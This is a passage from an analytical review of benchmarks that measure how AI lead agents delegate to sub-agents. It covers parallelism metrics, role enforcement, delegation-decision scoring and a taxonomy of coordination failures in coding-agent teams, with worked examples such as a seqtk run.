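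The four management measures hardly affect the ranking. For all but the weakest model, their mean lies between 76% and 81%, while the share of rounds completed ranges from 57% to 74%. Even with the lowest of those means, Fable 5 would have scored 56%, still ahead of the runner-up, Gemini 3.5 Flash, at 53.8%. The combined score therefore mostly reflects task completion, and the four measures viewed separately are a better guide to how a model manages sub-agents. Ten of the twelve models scored between 43.9% and 53.8% with only one run each, so their order is uncertain.

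Little of the work is programming. Python files make up about 3% of the tokens in the workspaces, so a model that sends the right specialist to the right recording may still be poor at dividing a program into modules.

### Running many sub-agents without saving time

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) restricts the lead agent further. The lead agent can't use any of the task's tools or answer by itself, and the harness hides part of the task's material from it. It can only create sub-agents, brief them, wait for them and combine their results.

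The benchmark has eight types of task with 50 samples each. They include solving competition mathematics problems, finding the right files on a simulated website, tracing a software failure through logs, writing long survey articles, and hunting for treasure on a hidden map. None of the tasks is to write a program. Every lead agent picks its sub-agents from the same six models, so choosing well is part of the test, and two lead agents may end up with different teams.

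Gao and colleagues separate the amount of parallel work from the time it saves. The parallelism rate is the average number of sub-agents running at once, counting only the time when at least one is running:

Parallelism rate = Σₖ nₖ Δtₖ / Σₖ Δtₖ

where nₖ is the number of sub-agents running during an interval of length Δtₖ. The parallelism gain divides the total time that all agents spent on model calls and tool calls by the time the run actually took:

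Parallelism gain = (T_model + T_tool) / T_wall

Suppose a lead agent plans for 10 minutes and starts three sub-agents. Two finish after 10 minutes, the third works for another 20, and the lead agent then spends 10 minutes combining the results. The rate is (3 × 10 + 1 × 20) / 30, or about 1.7. The agents work for 70 minutes in total and the run takes 50, so the gain is 70 / 50, or 1.4. Starting more short jobs alongside the slow one would raise the rate, but the run would still take 50 minutes.

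Among the ten lead models, Kimi K2.5 had the highest rate, but Gemini 3 Flash had the highest gain with only a moderate rate. Gao and colleagues conclude that time savings depend on how the lead agent arranges the work, not just on how many sub-agents run at once.

A high gain doesn't mean the team was faster than a single agent, because the formula compares the run with the same work done one step at a time. If a single agent could finish the example task in 40 minutes, the team would be 10 minutes slower despite its gain of 1.4. Duplicated work can also raise the gain. If three sub-agents investigate the same question, all their time counts in the numerator, although two of them contribute nothing new.

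### Weak integration and a missing baseline

Gao and colleagues also had a language model read the transcripts and score each lead agent from 0 to 100 on decomposition, delegation and integration. Integration scored lowest, with the largest drop on long articles and broad web searches, where the lead agent has to merge many partial results. That fits the failure on lua, where the team left two libraries unconnected.

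The evidence that integration is the weakest step is still fairly limited. To check the judge, a person scored 400 of the transcripts, and the correlations between the two sets of scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.79. These correlations show that the judge and the person ranked transcripts in a similar order, but they would be the same if the judge scored integration more harshly than the other two steps, which could make integration appear weakest when it isn't.

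The benchmark doesn't show whether a lead model gains by delegating, either. The best lead agent, GPT-5.4, scored 50.5 on average, while the best single agent, GPT-5 mini, scored 24.4. But only the six worker models attempted the tasks alone, and GPT-5.4 wasn't one of them, so the 26-point gap may simply be due to GPT-5.4 being a stronger model.

Claude Haiku 4.5, the only model in both groups, averaged 33.1 as a lead agent and 23.8 alone. In an extra experiment on four task types, Gao and colleagues let it keep revising its work alone until it had spent as much as its team. On long articles, this raised its score from 26.2 to 31.3, but the team scored 40.5. The team also scored higher on two of the other three task types. These results are better evidence than the averages that delegation helped, though Haiku's team could include five other models, so part of the gain may come from their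 different strengths.

### Enforcing roles through the operating system

Since a pass rate can hide one agent doing everything, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *TeamBench*, divide each task among three agents in separate containers:

| Agent | Can read | Can do |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | The full requirements | Send a plan to the executor |
| Executor | A short summary, the code and the planner's messages | Edit the code and run commands |
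| Verifier | The full requirements, the code and the executor's logs | Approve or reject the result |

No single agent can read the full requirements, change the code and approve the result. The benchmark has 851 task templates, 650 of them from GitHub bug reports, so it is much closer to programming than ClawArena-Team or SwarmBench.

Kim and colleagues ran 25 tasks with roles that existed only in the prompt, and again with enforced roles. The pass rates were 42.7% and 40.5%, too close to tell apart. With enforcement, verifiers' attempts to edit the executor's code fell from 256 to 72, but executors did their own planning more often (416 times, up from 261). The share of turns that broke a role stayed at about 6%.

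Separate containers also make it easier to see where information gets lost. On 15 tasks, the planners' messages contained an average of 79% of the critical terms from the requirements, but only 24% appeared in the executors' commands and output. The 24% is a lower bound on how much the executors used, since they can meet a requirement without repeating its wording. Still, an executor can ignore much of a fairly complete brief.

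Withholding the requirements from the executor is an artificial handicap, and Kim and colleagues measure how much of the damage a team repairs:

Index = (S_team − S_restricted) / (S_solo − S_restricted)

S_solo is the score of a single agent with full access, and S_restricted is the score of a single agent without the full requirements. If S_solo is 80%, S_restricted is 40% and the team scores 70%, the team has recovered 30 of the 40 lost points, so the index is 0.75. Only an index above 1 means the team beat the single agent with full access.

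With Gemini 3 Flash in every role, the team's mean score over 155 tasks was 0.5 points higher than the single agent's, which is not a significant difference. Kim and colleagues then divided the tasks into fifths by the single agent's score. The team was 15.7 points ahead on the lowest fifth and 8.8 ahead on the next, but 7 to 10 points behind on the other three. They conclude that teams help on tasks where a single agent struggles but lower the score where it already does well.

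That may be true, but part of the pattern would appear even if teams made no difference. Some tasks land in the lowest fifth because the single agent had an unlucky run, and almost any second attempt at those would score higher. Similarly, some tasks land in the highest fifth because of a lucky run, and almost any second attempt at those would score lower. An evaluator can avoid this by using one single-agent run to sort the tasks and a separate single-agent run to compare with the team.

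When verifiers gave a verdict, they approved 49% of the submissions that the grader failed. This rate ranged from 36% for GPT-5.4 Mini to 77% for Gemini 3 Flash. The verifiers could read the executor's test logs but couldn't run any tests, so a verifier with ordinary tools might do better.

Sign-off rules can also create an apparent advantage for teams. TeamBench's default grader fails any run without a valid sign-off file, which single agents often omit. *Global Coherence* (2026) reanalyses TeamBench's published runs of six models on 28 tasks. Under the default rule, teams passed 35.4% and fully informed single agents passed 15.9%. If runs don't fail solely because of a missing sign-off, the rates are 36.0% and 31.1%, which is not a significant difference. Kim and colleagues use this more lenient rule in their leaderboard.

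### Fixed workers on programming tasks

*LoopArena* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) applies the fixed-worker design to 80 long programming tasks. The lead agent has no coding tools and directs a single sub-agent, which always runs on Qwen3.7-Plus. Whenever the sub-agent finishes an assignment, a temporary copy of it writes a progress report. The lead agent reads the report and either gives the next assignment or ends the run. Each setup attempted every task three times.

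| What directs the sub-agent | Successful runs | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.5% | $2.61 |
| A script that repeats the goal | 31.3% | $9.47 |
| GLM 5.2 | 24.2% | $11.97 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.3% | $32.66 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 33.8% | $11.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.8% | $20.63 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 34.2% | $12.69 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.3% | $34.68 |

The script is a valuable control that the other benchmarks lack. It only restates the task whenever the sub-agent stops, yet it raises the score by 3.8 points over the undirected sub-agent. With GPT-5.5, the best lead agent, the score is 8.8 points higher than the undirected sub-agent's but only 5 points higher than with the script. With GLM 5.2 as the lead agent, the score was lower than with no lead agent. Because LoopArena uses one sub-agent, the lead agent never has to divide work among several or merge their code, so the benchmark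 tests supervision more than decomposition.

Wang and colleagues also wrote 160 multiple-choice questions in which a model picks the best next assignment from four. To find the right answers, they ran all four options from the same saved state under two schedules, and kept a question only if the same option did best under both. The questions take little compute to use, but accuracy on them may not predict how well a model does on a full task. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had the lowest accuracy, 43.1%, compared with 56.3% for Claude Opus 4.8, but the two tied on the full tasks.

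Directing a sub-agent can help more on shorter tasks. Liu (2026), in *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?*, used 200 bug fixes from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench. Claude Sonnet 4.6 led without access to the code, while sub-agents running the much cheaper GPT-5 mini explored the repository and wrote the fix. This team solved 62% of the tasks, compared with 60% for Sonnet alone and 51% for GPT-5 mini alone. When Sonnet only reviewed finished work, the team solved 53%, so most of the gain came from guiding the exploration and planning the fix. A fixed program moved the team from one phase to the next, so Sonnet did not have to make some of the decisions a lead agent normally makes.

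Removing the lead agent's tools may improve its results. In Liu's early trials, a lead agent with access to the repository tended to read a file and wrongly conclude that someone had already fixed the bug. Those versions solved at most one of five tasks, while a text-only version solved two. Five tasks are far too few to establish the effect. Lead agents in Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code can read the code, so a test that removes this access could miss this kind of mistake.

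If the lead agent keeps its tools, its own coding ability affects the score. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* compares lead agents on three tiers of GPT-5.6 (Luna, Terra and Sol, from weakest to strongest), all with Luna sub-agents. On ProgramBench, replacing a Luna lead with Terra raised the score by 20.9%, and replacing Terra with Sol raised it by another 15.4%. These lead agents delegated the planning and wrote the code themselves, so much of the improvement probably comes from better coding.

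The same experiment also includes a single-agent run for each lead model, which SwarmBench leaves out. All three lead models did better with Luna sub-agents than alone, but the team led by Terra still scored 10.3% below Sol working alone. Comparing each team with its own lead model working alone removes some of the effect of programming skill and helps a buyer decide whether to add sub-agents or pay for a stronger model.

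### From fixed workers to copies

A lead model's rank may depend on the sub-agents it gets. Xiong and colleagues note that stronger sub-agents could make up for a careless lead agent, while weaker sub-agents could force even a careful lead agent to grant too much access. A ranking obtained with Gemma sub-agents might therefore change if every model led copies of itself.

Some of these experiments happen to include a lead model that directs copies of itself. In LoopArena, Qwen3.7-Plus succeeded in 34.2% of runs when it directed a copy of itself and 27.5% when it worked alone, but directing the copy cost almost five times as much. In Liu's experiment, GPT-5 mini solved 21 of 50 tasks when it led copies and 22 when it worked alone, and it used about five times as many tokens when it led copies.

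Kim and colleagues tried all 27 ways of assigning three models to the three roles on 25 TeamBench tasks. The three teams made up of copies of one model passed about 18% of tasks on average, and the 24 mixed teams about 17%. The choice of planner made no clear difference, perhaps because a planner that can't see the code has limited influence on the result.

An evaluator could test the effect of copies more directly with two models, A and B, by running all four combinations of lead agent and sub-agents. Let s_AB be the score when A leads and the sub-agents run on B. Then s_AB − s_BB shows how much better A leads B's copies than B does, and

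s_AA + s_BB − s_AB − s_BA

is positive if the two teams of copies do better in total than the two mixed teams. A positive value could mean that models write briefs that suit their own copies. It could also mean that a strong lead agent gets more out of strong sub-agents, whichever model they run on. Choosing two models with similar single-agent scores makes the second explanation less likely.

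## Scoring the decision whether and what to delegate

Tests with fixed workers usually require the lead agent to delegate. In a real product, it can choose whether to delegate, and delegating can be a mistake. Claude Code, for example, did much worse on small bug fixes with sub-agents than without them. A good lead agent has to recognise such tasks and do them itself.

How often a model delegates doesn't show whether it can recognise which tasks benefit from delegation. In *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a benchmark of accounting work, Gemini 3.1 Pro started sub-agents in about one run in eight and Claude Fable 5 in 89% of runs. Yet Fable 5 scored 0.8 points lower in the harness that allowed sub-agents than in the comparison harness. Only Grok 4.5, which delegated in 69% of runs, gained significantly. *APEX-Accounting* attributes heavy delegation to the model's preference.

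### Missed and needless delegation

To score a delegation decision, an evaluator needs to know the right decision for each task. For MS-Eval, an October 2026 benchmark, Ding and colleagues wrote an ideal delegation plan for each of 166 office and research tasks. Their plans call for sub-agents in 89 of the tasks, and they judged that the lead agent would be efficient enough alone in the other 77.

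One task asks for a spreadsheet and a slide presentation on recent language-model papers. Its plan uses nine sub-agents. Two look up survey guidelines and candidate papers, five read one paper each, and two write the files. The lead agent picks the papers, merges the notes and checks the finished files.

Let N be the tasks whose plan calls for delegation, A the tasks the lead agent should do alone, and D the tasks on which it started at least one sub-agent other than a planner. Then

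Under-delegation rate = |N \ D| / |N|

Over-delegation rate = |A ∩ D| / |A|

GPT-5.6 Sol had an under-delegation rate of 7.8%, missing 7 of the 89 delegations, and an over-delegation rate of 93.5%, delegating needlessly on 72 of the other 77 tasks. The low under-delegation rate doesn't show good judgment, because the model delegated on 92% of the tasks that called for it and 94% of those that didn't. Its decisions had almost no relation to the annotators' labels. It was wrong on 79 tasks in total, two more than a lead agent that always delegated would have been.

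The total number of wrong decisions also doesn't distinguish missed delegations from needless ones. GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Claude Sonnet 5 were each wrong on 58 tasks, but GLM-5.3 missed 8 delegations and made 50 needless ones, Kimi K3 missed 45 and made 13, and Claude Sonnet 5 missed 35 and made 23. Which model is preferable depends on how serious each kind of mistake is.

The prompt can greatly change the rates of both missed and needless delegation. When DeepSeek V4 Flash could choose among a planner, an explorer and a coder, it missed 47 delegations and made 7 needless ones. With specialised sub-agents, such as a literature researcher and a report builder, it missed 15 and made 44 needless ones. The second prompt told the lead agent to give each subtask to the narrowest specialist that matched it. Both prompts also permitted delegation of any subtask that took more than one serial tool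 call and gave a checkable result, and most office tasks contain at least one such subtask. Ding and colleagues ran all eight models with the specialised sub-agents, so GPT-5.6 Sol may have made some of its 72 needless delegations because it was following the prompt.

### Matching sub-agents to the plan

A lead agent can be right to delegate and still hand out the wrong work. To check this, Ding and colleagues compare the sub-agents it launched to those in the plan. A language model labels each sub-agent by its job, choosing from 24 labels such as searching arXiv, querying a data warehouse or writing an Excel file. Sub-agents in the same group that do the same subtask count as one unit, so splitting a search among three sub-agents instead of five carries no penalty. An algorithm then pairs as many actual units with planned ones as it can, using each unit at most once.

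For task t, let E_t be the units the lead agent delegated, G_t the units in the plan and m_t the number of pairs. Over all tasks,

P = Σ m_t / Σ |E_t|

R = Σ m_t / Σ |G_t|

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Precision, P, is the share of delegated units that the plan contains, and recall, R, is the share of planned units that the lead agent delegated. F1 is high only if both precision and recall are high. Suppose a plan has five units and the lead agent delegates four, three of which are in the plan. Precision is 3/4, recall is 3/5 and F1 is 2/3.

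A task that needs no sub-agents has no planned units, so anything the lead agent delegates there lowers precision. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest recall of the eight models, 66.7%, but its precision was only 29.6%, for an F1 of 41.0%. The labels are coarse, so a sub-agent with a vague brief to search arXiv gets the same label as one with an excellent brief.

### Three utilities and one index

The other half of the score compares the team with a single agent on success, critical steps and cost. Success covers the tasks on which the lead agent delegated. Critical steps (which count only the slowest sub-agent in each group) and cost cover those it also completed. Each comparison becomes a utility between 0 and 100%:

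U_success = S_team / (S_team + S_single)

U_steps = K_single / (K_team + K_single)

U_cost = C_single / (C_team + C_single)

S is the success rate, K the average number of critical steps and C the average cost. A utility of 50% means the team and the single agent did equally well, and a higher one means the team did better. For steps and cost, (1 − U) / U gives the ratio of the team's average to the single agent's. A cost utility of 40%, for instance, means the team cost 1.5 times as much as the single agent.

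The combined index multiplies F1 by the mean of the three utilities. GLM-5.3's utilities were 50.8%, 52.7% and 40.5%, which means its teams succeeded about 3% more often than a single agent, took 10% fewer critical steps and cost 1.5 times as much. Its mean utility was 48.0% and its F1 was 51.1%, so its combined index was about 24.5% (the published 24.6% comes from unrounded figures).

| Model | Missed, of 89 | Needless, of 77 | F1 | Mean utility | Index | Change in success, all 166 tasks |
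|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 8 | 50 | 51.1% | 48.0% | 24.6% | +4.2 points |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 14 | 46 | 47.6% | 47.6% | 22.7% | +10.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 15 | 44 | 47.4% | 43.8% | 20.8% | 0.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 45 | 13 | 34.1% | 52.6% | 17.9% | +10.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 24 | 39 | 37.0% | 45.8% | 16.9% | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 72 | 41.0% | 38.0% | 15.6% | −21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 35 | 23 | 31.4% | 42.3% | 13.2% | −4.2 |
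| MiniMax-M3 | 71 | 7 | 15.5% | 41.0% | 6.3% | +3.6 |

The index is hard to read as a percentage, since a lead agent that followed every plan perfectly and did exactly as well as a single agent would score 50%. It also depends much more on F1, which varies by a factor of three across the models, than on the mean utility, which varies by a factor of 1.4. Kimi K3 was the only model whose teams beat the single agent on success, steps and cost, yet it ranks fourth, below DeepSeek V4 Flash, whose success rate didn't change. The utilities and the last column are more useful for choosing a model.

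### What happened when the lead agent got the plan

All of this depends on the plans being good. Ding and colleagues tested their quality by adding each task's plan to DeepSeek V4 Flash's prompt.

| DeepSeek V4 Flash with | F1 | Success utility | Step utility | Cost utility | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General sub-agents | 27.1% | 48.7% | 48.9% | 31.2% | 11.6% |
| Specialised sub-agents | 47.4% | 50.4% | 48.0% | 33.1% | 20.8% |
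| General sub-agents, planner first | 44.1% | 48.0% | 42.1% | 29.4% | 17.6% |
| General sub-agents and the ideal plan | 92.5% | 49.6% | 53.5% | 23.6% | 39.1% |

With the plan, delegation was almost perfect by the annotators' standard, with two missed delegations and one unnecessary one. The teams took 13% fewer critical steps than a single agent, but they cost 3.2 times as much and succeeded no more often.

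The index more than tripled compared with general sub-agents and no plan, but the mean utility fell slightly, from 42.9% to 42.2%. The whole rise therefore comes from F1, which in this case measures whether the model followed a plan it had just received. (The two means cover different tasks, 49 in one case and 88 in the other, so the small fall means little.)

The result makes sense given how the annotators worked. They derived each plan from the task description, the tools and the required files, aiming to run as much as possible in parallel and to keep exploratory work out of the lead agent's context. Neither aim takes account of cost, and only the second has much to do with success. A task that "calls for" delegation is thus one where sub-agents should save steps, and the plans did save steps. Judged only on success and speed, the plans were slightly better than a single agent, but they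 were poor value once cost was included.

Perhaps the plans were good and the sub-agents failed to carry them out. The experiment used one fairly small model, and a stronger one might have succeeded more often with the same plans. But the plans gave the model plenty of guidance. The one for the literature survey, for example, is longer than the task itself and specifies what each sub-agent should return and what the lead agent should verify.

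### Whether one plan can be the standard

Another problem with scoring against a single plan is that a lead agent can do well by ignoring it. On a task to survey papers and schedule follow-up work, the plan called for parallel researchers and writers. MiniMax-M3's lead agent did everything alone and succeeded in 48 steps, while the separate single-agent run failed at the 100-step limit. MS-Eval counts the lead agent's success as a missed delegation.

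In other cases the plan looks right. DeepSeek V4 Flash assigned five sub-agents to five research topics, as planned. It then gave the final report to a sixth, although the plan left that to the lead agent. The sixth took 70 steps, and the whole run had 97 critical steps, nearly twice the single agent's 51.

Ding and colleagues also compared the team and the single agent on every task with all eight models, which gave 1,328 pairs. They counted 625 pairs as beneficial, meaning that only the team succeeded, or that both succeeded and the team cost less or took fewer steps. The lead agent started no sub-agents in 305 of the beneficial pairs and 254 of the 703 adverse pairs, so the differences in those pairs must come from chance or from the longer prompt that the lead agent received. Among the remaining pairs, 320 were beneficial and 449 adverse. GPT-5.6 Sol accounts for most of that gap, and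 without it the counts are 291 and 319. Over all 1,328 pairs, only the team succeeded in 130 and only the single agent succeeded in 124.

The task texts can also specify whether and what to delegate. The literature survey task includes a note that "this is a multi-agent task" and that one sub-agent should write each file. A lead agent that delegates after reading this has followed an instruction, so the run reveals little about its judgement.

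Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Use Subagents*, instead derive the standard from the finished run. They treat each step as a point in a graph and draw an arrow to every later step that depends on it. Some arrows are bridges, meaning that removing one would split the graph in two. A bridge is a natural place to delegate because only one result has to cross it and the brief can be short. An annotator marks the bridges and checks whether the system split the work there.

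On AgentIF-OneDay, a set of everyday office tasks, runs had an average of 2.82 bridges. Each system's score in this analysis was its task score divided by the tokens it used. The precision of a system's splits correlated more strongly with this score than recall did. This may mean that needless splits do more damage than missed ones, but part of the correlation is built in because extra sub-agents use extra tokens. Bridges also depend on the route a particular run took, so an agent that approached the same task differently might produce other bridges or none.

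Both methods would be more convincing if two people annotated each task independently and the benchmark published how often they agreed. Where the annotators disagree, the benchmark could accept either plan.

### Better choices of model, same results

*DecisionBench* (May 2026) scores the narrower decision of which model should get a subtask. Each of 11 lead models attempts 425 tasks under five conditions, for a total of 23,375 task instances. The tasks come from GAIA (research questions for a general assistant), τ-bench (customer-service conversations) and BFCL (function calls over several turns). A lead model may delegate up to ten times per task to any of the other ten models, and the model it calls receives only the text of the subtask.

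The conditions differ in what information the lead model has about the other models. In one, it has only their names. In three, its prompt also describes their strengths and weaknesses, based on public claims in one condition, pass rates from a separate set of tasks in another, and summaries by two language models in the third. In the last, it can see the pass rates only by looking them up with a tool. For each delegation, a rule-based program infers which of seven skills the lead model was using, then checks whether the lead model chose the model with the best earlier pass rate on that skill.

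| What the lead model knows | Chose the best model | GAIA | τ-bench | BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | 14.2% | 40.7% | 69.5% | 53.6% |
| Public claims, in the prompt | 7.5% | 39.5% | 69.6% | 53.1% |
| Pass rates, in the prompt | 20.8% | 40.3% | 67.2% | 53.3% |
| Models' summaries, in the prompt | 15.5% | 39.3% | 69.2% | 52.9% |
| Pass rates, on request | 29.5% | 40.8% | 69.4% | 53.9% |

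Lead models made the best choice twice as often when they could look up the pass rates, but the quality of their final answers stayed flat. *DecisionBench* presents this as a reason to score the process as well as the outcome, since final scores alone would not show the improvement.

The doubling is less impressive in absolute numbers. When lead models were given only names, about 48 of 339 scored delegations went to the best model, compared with about 36 of 122 when they could request pass rates. The share doubled because lead models made far fewer bad choices, not because they made more good ones.

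It is also unsurprising that the scores didn't change, since lead models delegated on only 15% to 30% of GAIA tasks, about 10% of BFCL tasks and almost no τ-bench tasks. Suppose they delegate on 15% of tasks, an additional 15% of those delegations go to the best model, and each better choice raises the chance of success by 30 percentage points. The average score then rises by 0.15 × 0.15 × 30, or about 0.7 points. The experiment would probably have missed an improvement of that size, because the 95% interval for the effect of making pass rates available on request runs from −1.4 to +1.7 points.

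### How much better delegation could do

*DecisionBench* also estimates what ideal delegation choices would achieve. For each task in the names-only condition, it identifies the main skill and finds the model with the best earlier pass rate on that skill. It then assumes the lead model hands the entire task to that model, which succeeds at its earlier rate. If that model had passed 80% of the earlier tasks for the skill, the new task counts as 0.8 of a success.

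| | Measured score | Estimated ceiling | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 40.7% | 67.5% | 26.9 points |
| τ-bench | 69.5% | 84.8% | 15.3 |
| BFCL | 53.6% | 84.9% | 31.3 |

The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the lead model always identifies the skill correctly, that the new tasks are no harder than the earlier ones, that the chosen model receives all the context it needs, and that coordination costs nothing. *DecisionBench* estimates that the gaps would be 15.2, 6.4 and 19.0 points if lost context reduced the chosen models' success to 70% of their earlier rates. Even these figures appear to keep the lead model's own result on some tasks. Cutting the ceilings by 30% would instead leave gaps of about 6 points on GAIA and BFCL and put τ-bench below its measured score.

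This check doesn't account for the bias added by picking the best of eleven measured pass rates. Claude Opus 4.7's rate on one skill comes from only 11 tasks. If eleven models all had a true pass rate of 70% and each attempted 11 tasks, the best measured rate would average about 90% by luck alone.

The estimate may be too low in one respect, because it allows only one delegation per task. A lead model that sent each step to a different specialist might do better.

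The ceiling isn't relevant to delegation to copies, though, because a copy has the same pass rate as the lead model, so handing it the whole task would gain nothing by this calculation. The gap comes from replacing weaker models with stronger ones. It reaches 63 points for MiniMax-M2.5 on GAIA and is close to zero for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which already scored 93%.

### What a coding version would need

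Neither benchmark mainly tests coding. MS-Eval's sub-agents look things up and write office documents, and *DecisionBench* left its one software-engineering suite, SWE-Bench Pro, out of the main results because the test environment was unreliable. Code may also be harder to divide than office work. Yuan and colleagues found fewer bridges in runs on NL2Repo and on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. With DeepSeek V4 Pro on NL2Repo, a single agent scored 48.7%, and three general methods for dividing work among agents scored 41.0% to 47.4%. Yuan and colleagues' own system, which delegates only at predicted bridges, scored 49.2%.

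The labels would have to change first. "Write the spreadsheet" and "write the slides" are clearly separate jobs in an office task, but ten sub-agents working on a program may all be writing Python, so the labels would have to identify which module each one owns and which interfaces it relies on. A coding plan would also have to specify who may edit which files, since a third of the coordination failures that Li and colleagues found involved shared files or a shared environment.

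Matching against a single architecture would be unfair, however, because two good engineers may divide the same program differently. A team may also not divide the writing at all, as with the GPT-5.6 Sol teams that Lyu and colleagues ran on ProgramBench. Those teams scored slightly higher than single agents, but a reference plan with one sub-agent per module would give them an F1 near zero. It would be safer to check properties that any sound division has: every required part has an owner, no two sub-agents edit the same file at once, and any shared interface exists before the work that depends on it begins.

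The labels for whether to delegate should come from measurement. An evaluator could run each task with a single agent and with a team that has to delegate, repeating each several times because scores vary from run to run. Under the rule from the formal model, delegation is right if the gain in success is worth more than the extra cost. A third set of runs would let the lead agent choose whether to delegate. Its score is what it loses by not choosing the better option on each task, so a needless $2 sub-agent adds little to the loss, while missing a 30-point gain in success adds a lot.

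These labels apply only to the model they were measured on. With GPT-5.6 Sol, a team did far better than a single agent on atlas, the schema tool, but with GPT-6.1 Sol it did only slightly better, so an evaluator would have to measure the labels again for each new model.

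## Finding failures in the transcripts of a team

When a team scores lower than a single agent, the score doesn't show which step went wrong. The lead agent may have forgotten part of the program, started its sub-agents too late, or failed to connect what they wrote. Someone has to read the transcripts to find out.

### Collecting and labelling the runs

Li and colleagues read the transcripts of all 1,062 team runs in their comparison of Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code. Their procedure also works on a smaller scale.

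The first step is to save the timestamped transcripts of the lead agent and every sub-agent, along with the files the team produced and the test results. Li and colleagues then compared each team run with the same product's single-agent run on the same task. This makes it harder to blame delegation for a problem that the single agent also had.

Next, two annotators built a codebook, a list of named failure patterns with definitions. They read 50 runs without a fixed list, described every coordination problem they saw, and grouped the descriptions into patterns. In the main round, two of three annotators independently labelled each run. They chose every pattern that applied, wrote down their reasons, and left a run unlabelled if they found no problem. They then discussed their disagreements, and a senior author settled any that remained.

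The agreement figure has to come from the labels as they stood before that discussion. Li and colleagues report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of labels on which the annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random but at their own usual rates. If two people agree on 85% of labels and would agree on 35% by chance, kappa is 0.50 / 0.65, or 0.77. Li and colleagues obtained the same value, which is fairly high for judgements of this kind. But it is a single value for 28 patterns, 12 of which occur fewer than ten times, so we can infer little from it about how reliable the rare labels are.

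The annotators also knew each run's score. Once an annotator knows that a run failed, an ordinary decision can easily look like a mistake. An evaluator could reduce this bias by withholding the scores until the annotators finish labeling.

### Four kinds of coordination problem

The annotators found at least one problem in 650 of the 1,062 runs (61%), and 804 instances in total. Li and colleagues' taxonomy sorts the 28 patterns into four categories.

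| Category | Share of instances | What goes wrong | Commonest pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task orchestration | 28.5% | The lead agent divides the work badly | Too many sub-agents for the budget (19.2%) |
| Execution governance | 29.0% | The lead agent manages running sub-agents badly | Sub-agents cut off before they finish (15.9%) |
| Global context | 9.3% | Agents lack requirements, interfaces or earlier findings | Retries that repeat earlier work (3.1%) |
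| Shared state and merging | 33.2% | Agents overwrite or disturb one another's work | Overwritten deliverables (14.9%) |

Three patterns (too many sub-agents, early cut-offs and overwritten deliverables) make up exactly half of the instances. Overwritten deliverables are one type of concurrent write, in which several agents change the same or related files without coordinating. Concurrent writes account for 26.5% of all instances.

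A case from each category shows what the labels mean in practice.

- **Task orchestration.** Kimi Code had to rebuild a Python library called verifiers. Its lead agent gave five sub-agents the parsers, scripts, documentation, example environments and a mock client, but gave nobody the core environment module. One sub-agent reported that missing classes prevented it from testing its work. The finished package passed no tests.
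- **Execution governance.** In Claude Code, a lead agent had built and checked a Rust version of hopscotch-map and put it in the output folder. Close to the deadline, it began a ten-minute wait for an unfinished sub-agent, and time ran out before it could finish the run. The program still passed all 39 tests.
- **Global context.** While Kimi Code was rebuilding python-fsutil, one sub-agent wrote a function that returned file permissions as a number. Another wrote tests that expected text such as "755". The first combined test run had nine failures, which the lead agent then had to sort out.
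- **Shared state.** Two Claude Code sub-agents working on clog-cli both used the folder `/tmp/t1` for test data. One deleted and recreated it after the other had filled it, and the other unknowingly carried on with the wrong data.

A run labelled with a coordination problem can still succeed, as in the hopscotch-map case. Codex also passed the test on one task after a sub-agent had replaced the lead agent's main file with a differently organised version. The 804 instances are therefore coordination problems, many of which may have wasted time or money without affecting the score.

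Codex and Claude Code tend to have different problems. In Codex, where the lead agent keeps working while its sub-agents do, concurrent writes make up 62.9% of the instances. In Claude Code, 39.8% come from load imbalance, where some parallel activities use up the time that the essential work needs.

Each pattern's share also depends on the time limits. The two most common patterns, which together make up 35% of instances, involve running out of time or budget. With more time per task, both would probably be rarer, and problems with shared files would make up a larger share.

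### The seqtk run, minute by minute

Readers can use the Kimi Code run on seqtk, a tool for processing biological sequences, to practise diagnosing failures. At each point, they can ask whether the fault lies in the decomposition, the timing or the integration.

| Minute | What happened | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 17.5 | The lead agent tries out the reference program and writes the shared code | A sensible order of work, but it takes 44% of the time |
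| 17.5 | It assigns 22 subcommands to 20 sub-agents in one batch | Decomposition mostly sound: every command has an owner |
| 17.5 | It assumes a two-hour limit for the sub-agents, with 22.5 minutes left | Timing fails |
| 22.3 | The sub-agent for `listhet` reports back | The lead agent is waiting for the batch and does nothing |
| 26.7 | The sub-agent for `split` reports back | The same |
| 40 | The deadline stops the other 18 sub-agents | Integration never begins |

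The task was probably divided unevenly, because the `listhet` sub-agent finished in under five minutes while the one responsible for `seq` still had no source file after 22.5 minutes. But the briefs were thorough, and the division didn't make failure inevitable.

The timing error happened at minute 17.5, but its effects appeared only at the deadline. The harness was partly at fault, because Kimi Code's batch wait kept the lead agent from reacting to the first report at minute 22.3. In Codex, a lead agent could have kept writing commands itself and collected each result as it came in. The model was also at fault for delegating everything at once without checking that the batch would fit into the remaining time.

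A test that ran `seq -Q 64` failed with the error "unrecognized command" because the component it needed didn't exist. Someone who saw only the test results might have thought the lead agent had forgotten to connect a finished component. Besides the two sub-agents that reported back, only five had written source files, so even a lead agent that resumed work at minute 35 could have integrated at most seven assignments.

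The lead agent in this run wasted a good division of work, but a single agent might well have scored lower. The team passed 92 of 440 tests, or 21%, while Kimi Code's single agents averaged 1.5% on ProgramBench tasks under the same limit.

### Three ways in which sub-agents helped

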